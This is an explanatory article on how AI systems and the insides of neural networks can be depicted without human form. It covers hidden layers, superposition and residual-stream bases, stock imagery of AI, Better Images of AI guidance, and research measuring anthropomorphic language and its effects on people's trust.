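# Non-anthropomorphic representations of AI systems and of the insides of neural networks

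## What is a hidden layer, and why can it not simply be shown?

A non-anthropomorphic representation of an AI system is a picture, diagram, label or description that does not model the system on a person, such as the circles and lines of a textbook diagram or a coloured map of the numbers inside a system. Most of the systems that people now call AI, including the large language models behind chatbots, are artificial neural networks. These are programs that turn one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The idea dates from the 1940s, and researchers were publishing visualisations of such networks by the early 1990s, but the practice became common much later. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, traces its popularity to work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who projected what an image-recognition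 network had learned back into pixels.

An illustrator who leaves the human figure out of a picture of AI has to decide what to show instead. The obvious choice is the machinery itself, nearly all of which is in what engineers call hidden layers.

### A network small enough to draw

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, total), known as a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the unit's activation, which depends on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by running many examples through the network and shifting each weight a little in whichever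 direction reduces the error.

A neural network consists of layers of units, with each layer feeding the next. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. It is called hidden only because a user sees the input and the output but not the computation between them.

A very small network shows all of this at once. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its task is to output 1 when exactly one input is on. Its hidden layer has two units:

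h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is h1 − 2·h2. Only four inputs are possible, so one table covers everything the network can ever do.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output: h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 is zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the output subtracts h2 twice, cancelling the count of 2 from h1.

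The hidden layer is necessary here. Without it, the output would be a single weighted sum, a·x1 + b·x2 + c. The first row of the table forces c to be 0 and the next two rows force a and b to be 1, so the last row gives 2 instead of 0. The bend in the max function is also necessary. Without it, the output simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are off.

The second and third rows also have identical hidden activations, 1 and 0, so the difference between "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on" is lost in the hidden layer. The task does not require that difference, and nobody could recover it from h1 and h2.

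Scientific American's *Unveiling the Hidden Layers of Deep Learning* describes an interactive teaching tool that offers a larger version of this example. In this neural network "playground" by Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter, the user adds units and layers and watches the network separate blue dots from orange ones. One hidden layer with two units can separate an easy arrangement of dots, but a spiral is much harder.

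### What is inside, and what someone draws

Writers on AI use "representation" both for something inside a network and for a picture of it, so the two need separate names. An internal representation is a pattern of numbers inside a network that tracks something about the input and that later computation uses. The activation of h2 is an internal representation because it tracks whether both inputs are on, and the output depends on it. A depiction is anything made for a human observer, such as the table above, a diagram of the two units, or the words "both on" written beside h2.

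The condition about later use in that definition rules out properties that show up in the activations but don't affect the output. If we add a third hidden unit to the little network, h3 = max(0, x1), and give it a weight of zero in the output, its activation tracks x1 perfectly but affects nothing. A researcher who looked only at activations would find x1 there and might report that the network represents it. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates six levels of claim. The weakest is only that some procedure can extract a property from the activations. Stronger claims need an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and the network's behaviour shifts in the predicted way.

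A depiction can lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not match what the network computes, or readability, meaning that its observer cannot use it correctly. Faithfulness and readability conflict because a hidden layer's activations lie in an abstract vector space, whose points are long lists of numbers. Hohman and colleagues cite a definition by Grégoire Montavon and co-authors in which an interpretation maps an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of. Images and text are such domains, but abstract vector spaces are not.

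A depiction can be human-centred without being anthropomorphic. An anthropomorphic depiction, such as a robot's face or the sentence "h2 notices that both inputs are on", attributes human form, mind or motives to the system. A human-centred depiction uses human categories. The labels "logical AND" on h2 and "dog-snout detector" on a unit in an image classifier are human-centred in this sense, though neither is anthropomorphic. A grid of grey squares whose brightness follows the activations comes close to being neither, but an observer would learn little from it.

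Pictures of AI without robots can therefore still rely a good deal on human concepts. Often this is harmless, as with h2, whose human label is exactly right. It becomes a risk when the network's distinctions do not match the available words. A depiction can also combine a non-anthropomorphic drawing with anthropomorphic text. The playground draws dots, lines and colours, with line thickness showing the size of a weight. Scientific American explains the thickness as the "confidence" of each neuron's prediction and compares it to connections strengthening in a brain.

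### The same table with 49,152 columns

Language models use the same arithmetic with one addition, called the residual stream. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a list of numbers to each position. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, every layer computes a result from the list at each position and the lists at other positions, then adds that result to the list. The residual stream is this running list at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The usual account of the residual stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

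Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B is a small language model by current standards. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Phan, 2026) gives its dimensions as 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. Reading the residual stream once after each layer yields 24 × 2,048 = 49,152 numbers for a single token. A person reading one number per second would need more than thirteen and a half hours for that token, and about 284 days for a passage of 500 tokens. This leaves out the activations inside each layer and the weights, of which there are roughly 1.7 billion, going by the model's name.

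A table of all possible inputs would also be far too large to show. With a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts.

All of these numbers are easy to obtain. Liquid AI has put the model online for download, and a few lines of code will print any activation in it. For their evaluation, Furuichi and Phan ran the model over 220 Wikipedia articles, a total of 326,916 tokens. The output of the single layer they worked with came to about 670 million numbers, and they had each one at the full precision the computer stores.

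They did not have column headings. In the table for the little network, "h1" and "h2" have meanings that anyone can check against four rows. In LFM3-1.7B, a researcher can establish that the 512th number at layer 14 is 0.83 for a certain word (an invented but typical example) and still not know what the 0.83 stands for. Reading the numbers faster would not help, and neither would plotting all the positions as dots on a flat map, which has to discard most of the 2,048 dimensions.

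### Units that respond to unrelated things

The natural way to find out what a unit represents is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. In the paper's ideal classifier, one unit would respond to the colour red, another to left-facing curves and another to dog snouts. Properties of the input that a network encodes in this way are called features.

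Real networks only partly fit the ideal. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues found that units with a single clean meaning are rare in large language models. Networks also use distributed coding, in which a feature appears as a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A single column then cannot be given an accurate heading, even if the feature itself is ordinary.

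One cause of this is that features can lie along directions that don't line up with individual units, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with two features and two units. Suppose feature A activates only the first unit and feature B only the second. As points on a plane, A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). Now turn both by 45 degrees, so that A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now responds equally to A and B, so it looks polysemantic. But no information is lost, because the two directions are still at right angles and turning the plane back restores the original code exactly.

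That suggests looking for directions in activation space instead of studying individual units. It also raises the question of whether any one choice of axes for a layer is more correct than another.

### Why the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary

The hidden layer of the two-unit network has special axes because the max function acts on h1 and h2 separately. Replacing them with mixtures, such as their sum and difference, would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A transformer's architecture does not give its residual stream a privileged basis. Layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it through weighted sums, so rotating the stream does not change the result if the weights are rotated to match.

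Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, currently (3, 1), and a unit in the next layer weights them by 2 and 1. The unit's total is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the numbers to (1.41, 2.83), and rotating the weights by the same angle changes them to 0.71 and 2.12. The total is now 1.41·0.71 + 2.83·2.12, which is still 7 up to rounding. The first coordinate has fallen from 3 to 1.41, but this doesn't affect any later stage of the computation.

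*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that a whole model can be rotated without changing its outputs if the same rotation is applied to every matrix of weights that takes input from the residual stream or adds output to it. The normalisation step in many models does not prevent this, because it divides the list by its overall size, which a rotation does not change. Two files of weights can therefore differ in nearly every number and still contain the same model, with identical outputs. A chart of coordinate 512 would look different for each file, and neither chart would be more correct than the other.

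The architecture permits any choice of axes for the residual stream, but training can favor particular ones. Tim Dettmers had noticed that in large transformers certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates, and none should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are common. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, as expected if the axes were arbitrary.

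Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for what singled out the original axes. They rotated the weights of a finished model, and its performance barely changed, which confirmed that the finished model does not depend on the axes. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the ordinary model, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computation and not in the stream. They tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, supports this explanation. It replicated the outliers in a small model of 12 million parameters, and they disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

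The reason is that Adam scales the change to each weight using a running average of that weight's own squared gradients (the gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment to make). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that squaring numbers one by one and then rotating them gives a different answer from rotating first, so Adam's path depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights. Singh tested this in attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, using pairs of models that began as the same function in rotated coordinates. Each pair stayed together under plain gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the relevant weight products were 56% apart. The experiment did not examine the axes of the residual stream, but it shows the proposed mechanism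 operating in a transformer.

The most recent evidence goes beyond outliers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained language models show similar patterns of response along individual residual-stream coordinates. This may be because a coordinate receives most of its input from a few units inside the layers and inherits their pattern, an explanation the paper leaves for future work. The paper also warns that a privileged axis need not stand for one thing, so a coordinate can recur across models and still have no single label that fits it.

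### Three features in two dimensions

Rotation is not a full explanation, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A space with 2,048 dimensions can therefore represent at most 2,048 features without interference between them. A language model could plausibly use many more. Representing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition.

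A layer with two units can store three features without loss if only one is active at a time. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows start from a common point, 120 degrees apart. The layer scales the arrow of each active feature by that feature's strength, adds the results, and stores the resulting point as two numbers. To read a feature back, one measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If a single feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. A threshold at zero, the same max function as before, sets the two negative readings to 0 and leaves 1, 0, 0, which are the original strengths.

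The trouble begins when features coincide.

| Active features and strengths | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are equally active, the decoder recovers the correct two, but at half their strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is lost. When all three are equally active, their arrows cancel and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoding method could tell these two inputs apart.

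Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they then seldom coincide. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%. Many properties of text seem to be sparse. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King.

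The arrangement also makes polysemantic units unavoidable. Any axis in the plane is perpendicular to at most one of the three arrows, so each of the two units must respond to at least two of the features, however the axes are turned. The plane is the least favourable setting for sharing a layer, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with many dimensions can therefore hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two.

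Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about the idea, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) finds the modern notion already in work by Sanjeev Arora and co-authors and by Gabriel Goh, as one type of the older idea of distributed representation. The 2022 paper demonstrated it in tiny networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always active kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

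Later work has kept the core of this picture but corrected it in several places. One correction concerns when a feature counts as present. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two features share a single number, which one raises and the other lowers. If the features are sparse, a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly. The best linear decoder, a weighted sum without a threshold, never accounts for more than half of the variation in either. Researchers often use a linear decoder to test for a feature, but a poor score on that test does not show that the feature is absent.

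Even with superposition, a hidden layer may not have room for every feature. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 toy model on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width of the hidden layer. Below a critical width, some features got a proper direction and the rest got almost none, although the two groups did not differ in the data. Above that width, every feature got a proper direction. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, with a logarithmic factor.

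The largest revision to the 2022 account is that interference can be useful when features are correlated. That account used mostly independent features and treated interference as noise for the threshold to remove, but words are not independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network trained to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions. Because the presence of one word is evidence for the other, the leak from "December" pushes the readout of "Christmas" the right way. Under tight compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, related words clustered together instead of spreading apart. How features overlap in a real model therefore depends on the statistics of its training text as well as on the shortage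 of room.

In all these toy experiments, the experimenter wrote the list of features in advance. In a trained language model such as LFM3-1.7B, the list is unknown, and researchers have to estimate it from the activations. They can do this, for instance, with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation up into a few candidate features.

### Opacity without secrecy

People who call AI a black box may mean different obstacles to understanding it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three: companies or states deliberately conceal how a system works, the people affected lack technical training, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way humans reason about meaning.

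The remedies differ accordingly. If a company keeps its weights secret, a court or a regulator can in principle order it to disclose them. People who lack training can be taught, and the little network above is simple enough for a first lesson. Neither obstacle applies to a competent engineer studying LFM3-1.7B, who can download it and follow each multiplication. But after the engineer has done so, the 49,152 columns still have no labels, the axes are still arbitrary, and the features still overlap.

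The builders of a language model cannot simply look up what its hidden layers represent either, because they don't choose the weights themselves. The designer of the two-unit network decided that h2 should stay inactive until both inputs were on, and chose the −1 to make it do so. The engineers of a language model choose the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, the training text and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The algorithm then produces the weights by reducing error, and neither the engineers nor any step of the procedure records what a coordinate or a direction stands for. Hohman and colleagues found that even developers have difficulty working out why their own model misclassifies a given input.

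## How do common images and words make AI look human, and does it matter?

The public sees hardly any of these numbers. An article about a language model is more likely to carry a stock image, a ready-made picture from an agency's database. Often it shows a white robot, a glowing brain, or a robot hand reaching towards a human one. The text may say that the model "understands" a question or "struggles" with arithmetic. Both the image and the wording are anthropomorphic depictions of a long chain of weighted sums.

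### Robots, brains and touching hands

The touching hands come from *The Creation of Adam*, Michelangelo's fresco in the Sistine Chapel, in which God reaches out to give life to the first man. In the AI versions, a robot hand or a hand drawn in points of light replaces one of the two hands, often with a spark added between the fingertips. The European Commission used one of these images on the web page of its expert group on AI.

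The anthropologist Beth Singler collected 79 such images, nearly all of them through Google image searches. She found 38 of them on sites that sell stock pictures. In 53 of the 79, the machine is on the left, in Adam's place, and the human is in God's. The other 26 reverse the positions. Taken literally, this would mean that AI is creating humanity, but Singler attributes the difference to design choices. All the human hands were white, and all were male except those of one woman, who appears twice in mirror image.

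Singler was looking for this motif, so her sample shows how it varies but not how common it is. A test in the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Generative AI models generate AI hype* gives a better idea of how often AI is shown in human form. The testers typed four phrases into an early version of Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from text, and examined 20 pictures for each. For "artificial intelligence in healthcare", 19 pictures had humanoids and only one had anything related to medicine. "Artificial intelligence in science" also gave 19 pictures with humanoids and only one related to science. The other two phrases produced humanoids more than 90% of the time. On the stock site Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" showed humanoids or robots.

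The testers suspect that Stable Diffusion learned to draw robots for "artificial intelligence" from stock photos in its training data, since such programs sometimes reproduce stock agencies' watermarks. They also warn of a loop in which newspapers publish the generated pictures and later programs train on them, but they did not measure one. When they typed "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared, although machine learning is the technique behind most current AI, so the robots seem to be tied more to the phrase than to the technology. The test used only twenty pictures per phrase from one early program, so it is weak evidence about today's image generators.

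### The advice from Better Images of AI

Better Images of AI is a non-profit collaboration that opened a free picture library in December 2021 to give editors an alternative to the common images of AI. Its guide for people who choose or make such pictures, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), lists eight things to avoid. Dihal and Duarte based the guide on four roundtables and four workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, research, policy and the arts.

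| What to avoid | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism, such as humanoid robots | Hides the responsibility of the makers and suggests that AI has free will |
| The human brain | Suggests that machines can do, or soon will do, anything a brain can |
| Variations on *The Creation of Adam* | Makes AI seem god-like and its developers divine |
| White robots | Associates intelligence with being white |
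| White men in suits | Leaves out developers, data labellers and miners |
| Science fiction references | Shapes expectations more than any existing technology does |
| Descending code | Recalls the *Matrix* films, or looks like a wall of meaningless symbols |
| The colour blue | Can seem male, clinical and distant, and encourages resignation |

Only some of these objections concern human form. Images of descending code show no person, but a viewer learns no more from them than from a printout of 49,152 activations. Some objections are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see that a chatbot has no body, so a picture of a humanoid robot misrepresents it. The claim that blue makes people resigned is about psychology, and Dihal and Duarte support it with an article from a philosophy journal.

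They recommend four principles instead: honesty, humanity, necessity and specificity. Honesty means showing only what the system can do, which rules out a humanoid with a stethoscope in an article on medical AI. Humanity means showing the people who build, train and use the technology, so a picture that follows the guide may include people as long as none of them represents the AI. Necessity means asking whether the picture has to show AI at all, since a farm may illustrate a story about AI in agriculture better than a computer would. Specificity means matching the picture to the particular technology or its effects.

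Most of this advice leads illustrators to show what surrounds a system and gives little help with drawing the computation itself. A designer at one of the roundtables asked how to represent technology that has no physical device, and the question is still open for anyone who wants to draw a hidden layer.

Whether a picture of AI is accurate also depends on the technology. Dihal and Duarte write that AI technologies are highly specialised, which fits a face-recognition system but not a general-purpose chatbot. They object to pictures in which AI seems to act independently, but some current systems do carry out tasks with some autonomy, and a picture that hid this would also mislead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), calls such a system an "agentic tool". It can pursue goals that people specify, within limits that people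 set, and the term does not imply human motives or moral responsibility.

The project has continued since 2025, largely by encouraging more people to make pictures. In January of that year it announced the winners of a public competition, according to AIhub's *Public competition for better images of AI winners announced* (2025). The same article describes a commissioned collection that the collage artist Hanna Barakat based on her research into AI narratives and marginalised communities. *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (Smith, 2025), published the same month, describes a 38-page manual on making pictures of AI from archive material. The design group AIxDESIGN and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision produced the manual, with Better Images of AI as adviser.

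Better Images of AI's *Images of AI library* is still free to use with credit. Sonntagsblatt's *Kostenlose Bilder*, a German article, lists data collection, image labelling and digital infrastructure among the library's subjects. The library also includes allegorical pictures, such as one of explorers crossing icy cliffs above a grid of blue electric circuits.

Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, calls the prevailing style of AI images the "deep blue sublime" and notes that algorithms help keep familiar images dominant. AIhub illustrated his post with a microscope photograph of a graphics chip that looks like a large city seen from above. The photograph shows real hardware and nothing that resembles a person, but it would look the same whether the chip was used to run a language model or a video game.

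### From "wishful mnemonics" to a score

People have complained about the words used for AI since at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. These are names that describe what programmers hope parts of a program will be able to do. A programmer who names a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and then trying to convince someone that G0034 performs some part of understanding. The label "both on" for the unit h2 passes this test.

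In 1985 Edsger Dijkstra, another computer scientist, made a similar complaint, calling anthropomorphism "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is" (quoted in Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*). Grammar may be part of the reason. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" puts ChatGPT in the place of a speaker, even though the sentence makes no claim about a mind.

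A list of forbidden words would miss many such cases. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a measure that uses pronouns instead. English speakers generally use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so the pronoun that best fits a sentence is a clue to how the sentence presents its subject. Their procedure takes a sentence that mentions a system and replaces the system's name with a blank. RoBERTa, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, then assigns a probability to every word that could go there. The score is

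A = ln [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

The upper term also includes "him" and "her", and the lower one includes "its". A score of 0 means human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one, and −1 means the reverse. The score of a longer text is the average over its sentences.

Cheng and colleagues give a score of 1.9 to a sentence that begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" and adds that they make things up. With the name removed, the sentence starts "____ don't actually think", and RoBERTa must have given human pronouns nearly seven times the probability of non-human ones in the blank, since e^1.9 ≈ 6.7. By contrast, "Our approach delivers forecast improvements over a competitive benchmark" scores −5.5, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 245 times as likely.

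The first of these sentences gets a high score even though it denies that language models think, because the surrounding words usually go with people and the method ignores the "don't". The score is partly right, since the rest of the sentence does describe the models as making things up, but it doesn't separate the denial from the attribution. Plurals also cause trouble, since the natural word for the blank is "they", which is in neither list because English uses it for both people and things. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that the method still works for plurals.

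To test the score, two of its developers read 400 sentences without seeing their scores and marked those that implied feeling, action or thought. On the 300 sentences picked at random, they agreed only moderately at first (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but reached 0.87 after discussion. Sentences they marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the relation is loose, with correlations, converted from the published statistics, of about 0.24 for the random sentences and 0.34 for the other 100, which covered the whole range of scores. The score is therefore much better suited to comparing large collections of text than to judging a single sentence.

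### How common the language is in research

Cheng and colleagues applied the score to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023. Scores rose over time, and papers on language models scored higher than others. Headlines of news articles that cited the papers scored higher still but showed no clear rise.

Ibrahim and Cheng extended the work to newer papers and, to make the result easier to interpret, counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. They applied this rule to the 158,847 computer science abstracts posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

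They also counted abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, where the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. These levels are hard to reconcile with the arXiv figures, because researchers can't have tripled their use of such language between the end of 2022 and January 2023, and language processing was one of the fields that used it most in the earlier study. The two collections probably differ in ways that affect the count, so the trend within each is more informative than a comparison between them.

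Within the ACL Anthology, interpretability was among the three subfields with the highest rates of anthropomorphic language, along with ethics and dialogue systems, while syntax and semantics were among the lowest. Interpretability researchers study what hidden layers represent, and they produce many of the diagrams, maps and labels used in non-anthropomorphic depictions. Such a depiction can pair a neutral drawing with anthropomorphic text, as the neural network playground does.

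Some of the rise may come from technical vocabulary. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences in Ibrahim and Cheng's data include "understand" and "mislead", but also "train", "prompt" and "achieve". Engineers use "prompt" to mean giving a model text to continue, so a boom in papers about prompting could raise the count even if nobody's view of the models changed. "Learn" is also among the verbs most typical of high scores, although the two readers in the original test decided not to mark it when it meant capturing patterns in data.

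The score can also be too low. One of Cheng and colleagues' low-scoring examples is a news sentence that credits DeepMind with models able to mimic human cognition. The sentence explicitly compares the models with people, but "it" or "its" probably fits the blank well enough. Cheng and colleagues also think the score underestimates the total, because RoBERTa learned from text in which such metaphors were already common. Where writers routinely say that a program "knows" something, "it knows" becomes an ordinary phrase.

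### Do these depictions change what people believe?

Dihal and Duarte write that misleading pictures hinder understanding, damage trust and create fear of technologies that do not exist. These effects are plausible, but their guide supports them with expert opinion and analyses of images, and reports no comparison between people who saw pictures of robots and people who saw other pictures. AI Snake Oil mentions a survey in which 25% of the British public defined AI as robots, and attributes this partly to the media. People may have learned this definition from stock pictures or from films, and editors may choose pictures of robots because readers already expect them.

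A researcher can separate these explanations only by changing the depiction while keeping the system the same. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues did this with words in *Conceptual metaphors impact perceptions of human-AI collaboration* (2020). In the main study, 260 people used a chat agent after reading a description that compared it to a type of person, such as a toddler. A hidden human wrote the agent's replies without knowing which description the user had read. Users were more willing to use the agent again and cooperate with it when the description had suggested low competence rather than high competence. In a separate study, descriptions suggesting competence and warmth made people more willing to try an agent.

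The description clearly affected people's judgement, but a more impressive one did not simply produce more trust, probably because users compared the agent with what the description had led them to expect. The experiment compared descriptions of the agent as different kinds of people, so it doesn't show what happens when someone describes the agent as a machine.

Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) came closer to that comparison in *Believing anthropomorphism*. In an online experiment with 2,165 Americans, a simulated language model called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text with speech. When the answers included speech, participants saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Using "I" had a less consistent effect, raising accuracy ratings and lowering perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested.

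Both experiments concern a system that someone is using, and neither tested a picture beside a news article. They measured participants' trust and willingness to use a system, not their understanding of how it works or their views on AI policy. The experiments support the general idea that depictions influence people, but the more specific claim that a picture of a glowing brain gives newspaper readers false beliefs about AI needs a separate test.

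People do not always like human-like wording. Cheng's lecture slides, *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, summarise an analysis of datasets in which users chose between chatbot replies. Overall, users preferred the less human-like reply. Some found it more to the point, and others disliked a chatbot that apologised without being able to feel sorry. These users were judging the style of replies, so we can't infer how a description of the system would have affected them.

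The same slides report that researchers collected about 12,000 completions of "AI is like ...", including "a tool", "a child" and "a thief", over twelve months in 2023 and 2024. Over that time the human-likeness of the answers rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%. Chatbots were spreading and improving over the same period, so people's experience with them may explain the change just as well as media coverage does.

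People may still see a human figure in a depiction that doesn't contain one. Freire and colleagues discuss a classic animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel whose only characters are geometric shapes, such as triangles and circles. Viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. They could tell the same kind of story about an animated diagram of a neural network in which signals move from layer to layer.

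Swapping individual words has similar limits. In another project described in Cheng's slides, participants rewrote chatbot replies to make them less human-like. In one reply, "I was a young teenager from 08-12" became "I was a young AI". The new wording makes clear that the speaker is a machine but still implies that it had a childhood.

### Where human comparisons have helped

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers should keep the human comparisons that work and put more effort into approaches that do without them, a position they call "both-and". One of their examples of a useful comparison is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to work through a problem step by step, as a teacher might ask a pupil, and which improved results on complex tasks. Another is instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable answers so that it responds to a request instead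 of continuing the text. They also credit the comparison with conversation for making chat interfaces easy to use.

Cheng and colleagues describe a double bind for researchers. Phrases like "Think step-by-step" suggest that a model has a mind, but they also improve its performance, so users have a practical reason to address it as if it were a person.

Ibrahim and Cheng warn that a useful comparison can become the only one anybody tries. People often reason in sentences, for example, so engineers had models write out their reasoning in sentences. Shibo Hao and colleagues instead fed the activations of the model's last hidden layer back in as the next input, without first turning them into a word. This method doesn't assume that reasoning needs language, but it also removes the written steps, which an observer could read whether or not they matched the model's computation.

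"Hallucination", the usual word for a fluent but false answer, is another case because it suggests faulty perception. Ibrahim and Cheng object that the word obscures the fact that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting the next token. They acknowledge that, among its uses, the human term gives researchers a short name for a recognisable problem.

Several of Ibrahim and Cheng's other examples are human-centred without being anthropomorphic. Testing a model with exam questions written for students does not attribute a mind to it, although the test may miss errors that no student would make. Cutting text into pieces of words, which they classify as a human-like approach, does not attribute a mind to the model either. Common methods choose the pieces by how often strings of letters occur, so they need not match the units a linguist would choose. Ibrahim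 and Cheng's argument is stronger when they point to a specific alternative, such as processing text as raw bytes, which can make a model less sensitive to spelling errors. They also ask for new metaphors that fit the distinctive properties of language models, and researchers have already proposed several.

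## Which conceptual models of AI do without a person, and what do they predict?

Comparing an AI system to something familiar is useful if it leads people to expect the right behaviour. Thinking of a chatbot as a library leads people to expect different failures than thinking of it as an actor does, and experiments can test many of these expectations. Describing a language model as a device for predicting text is the comparison closest to the arithmetic it performs.

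### A device for predicting text

Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, describe how a language model is used to generate text. A program chooses one of the tokens to which the model gives a high probability, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. Their example is the question "In which city is the oldest train station in the world?", for which the most probable next token might be "Manchester". They argue that a model that gives this answer does not know what a train station is or remember any facts. It has learned from texts in which "oldest", "train station" and "Manchester" often occur together.

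This argument concludes too much about the mechanism from the training task. Training favours any internal computation that makes the right token probable, and counting which words occur together is not always enough to do that. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", which a network can continue reliably only if it has some procedure for multiplying. So we can't tell from the training task what happens in the hidden layers, but it may still help us predict where errors will occur.

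In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predict a system's behavior from the pressures that shaped it. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and borrow it from the study of animals and human cognition. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds and find them again months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on buried seeds. A biologist who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed this result. For a language model, the corresponding pressure is to predict each word of internet text from the words before it, which is called autoregression.

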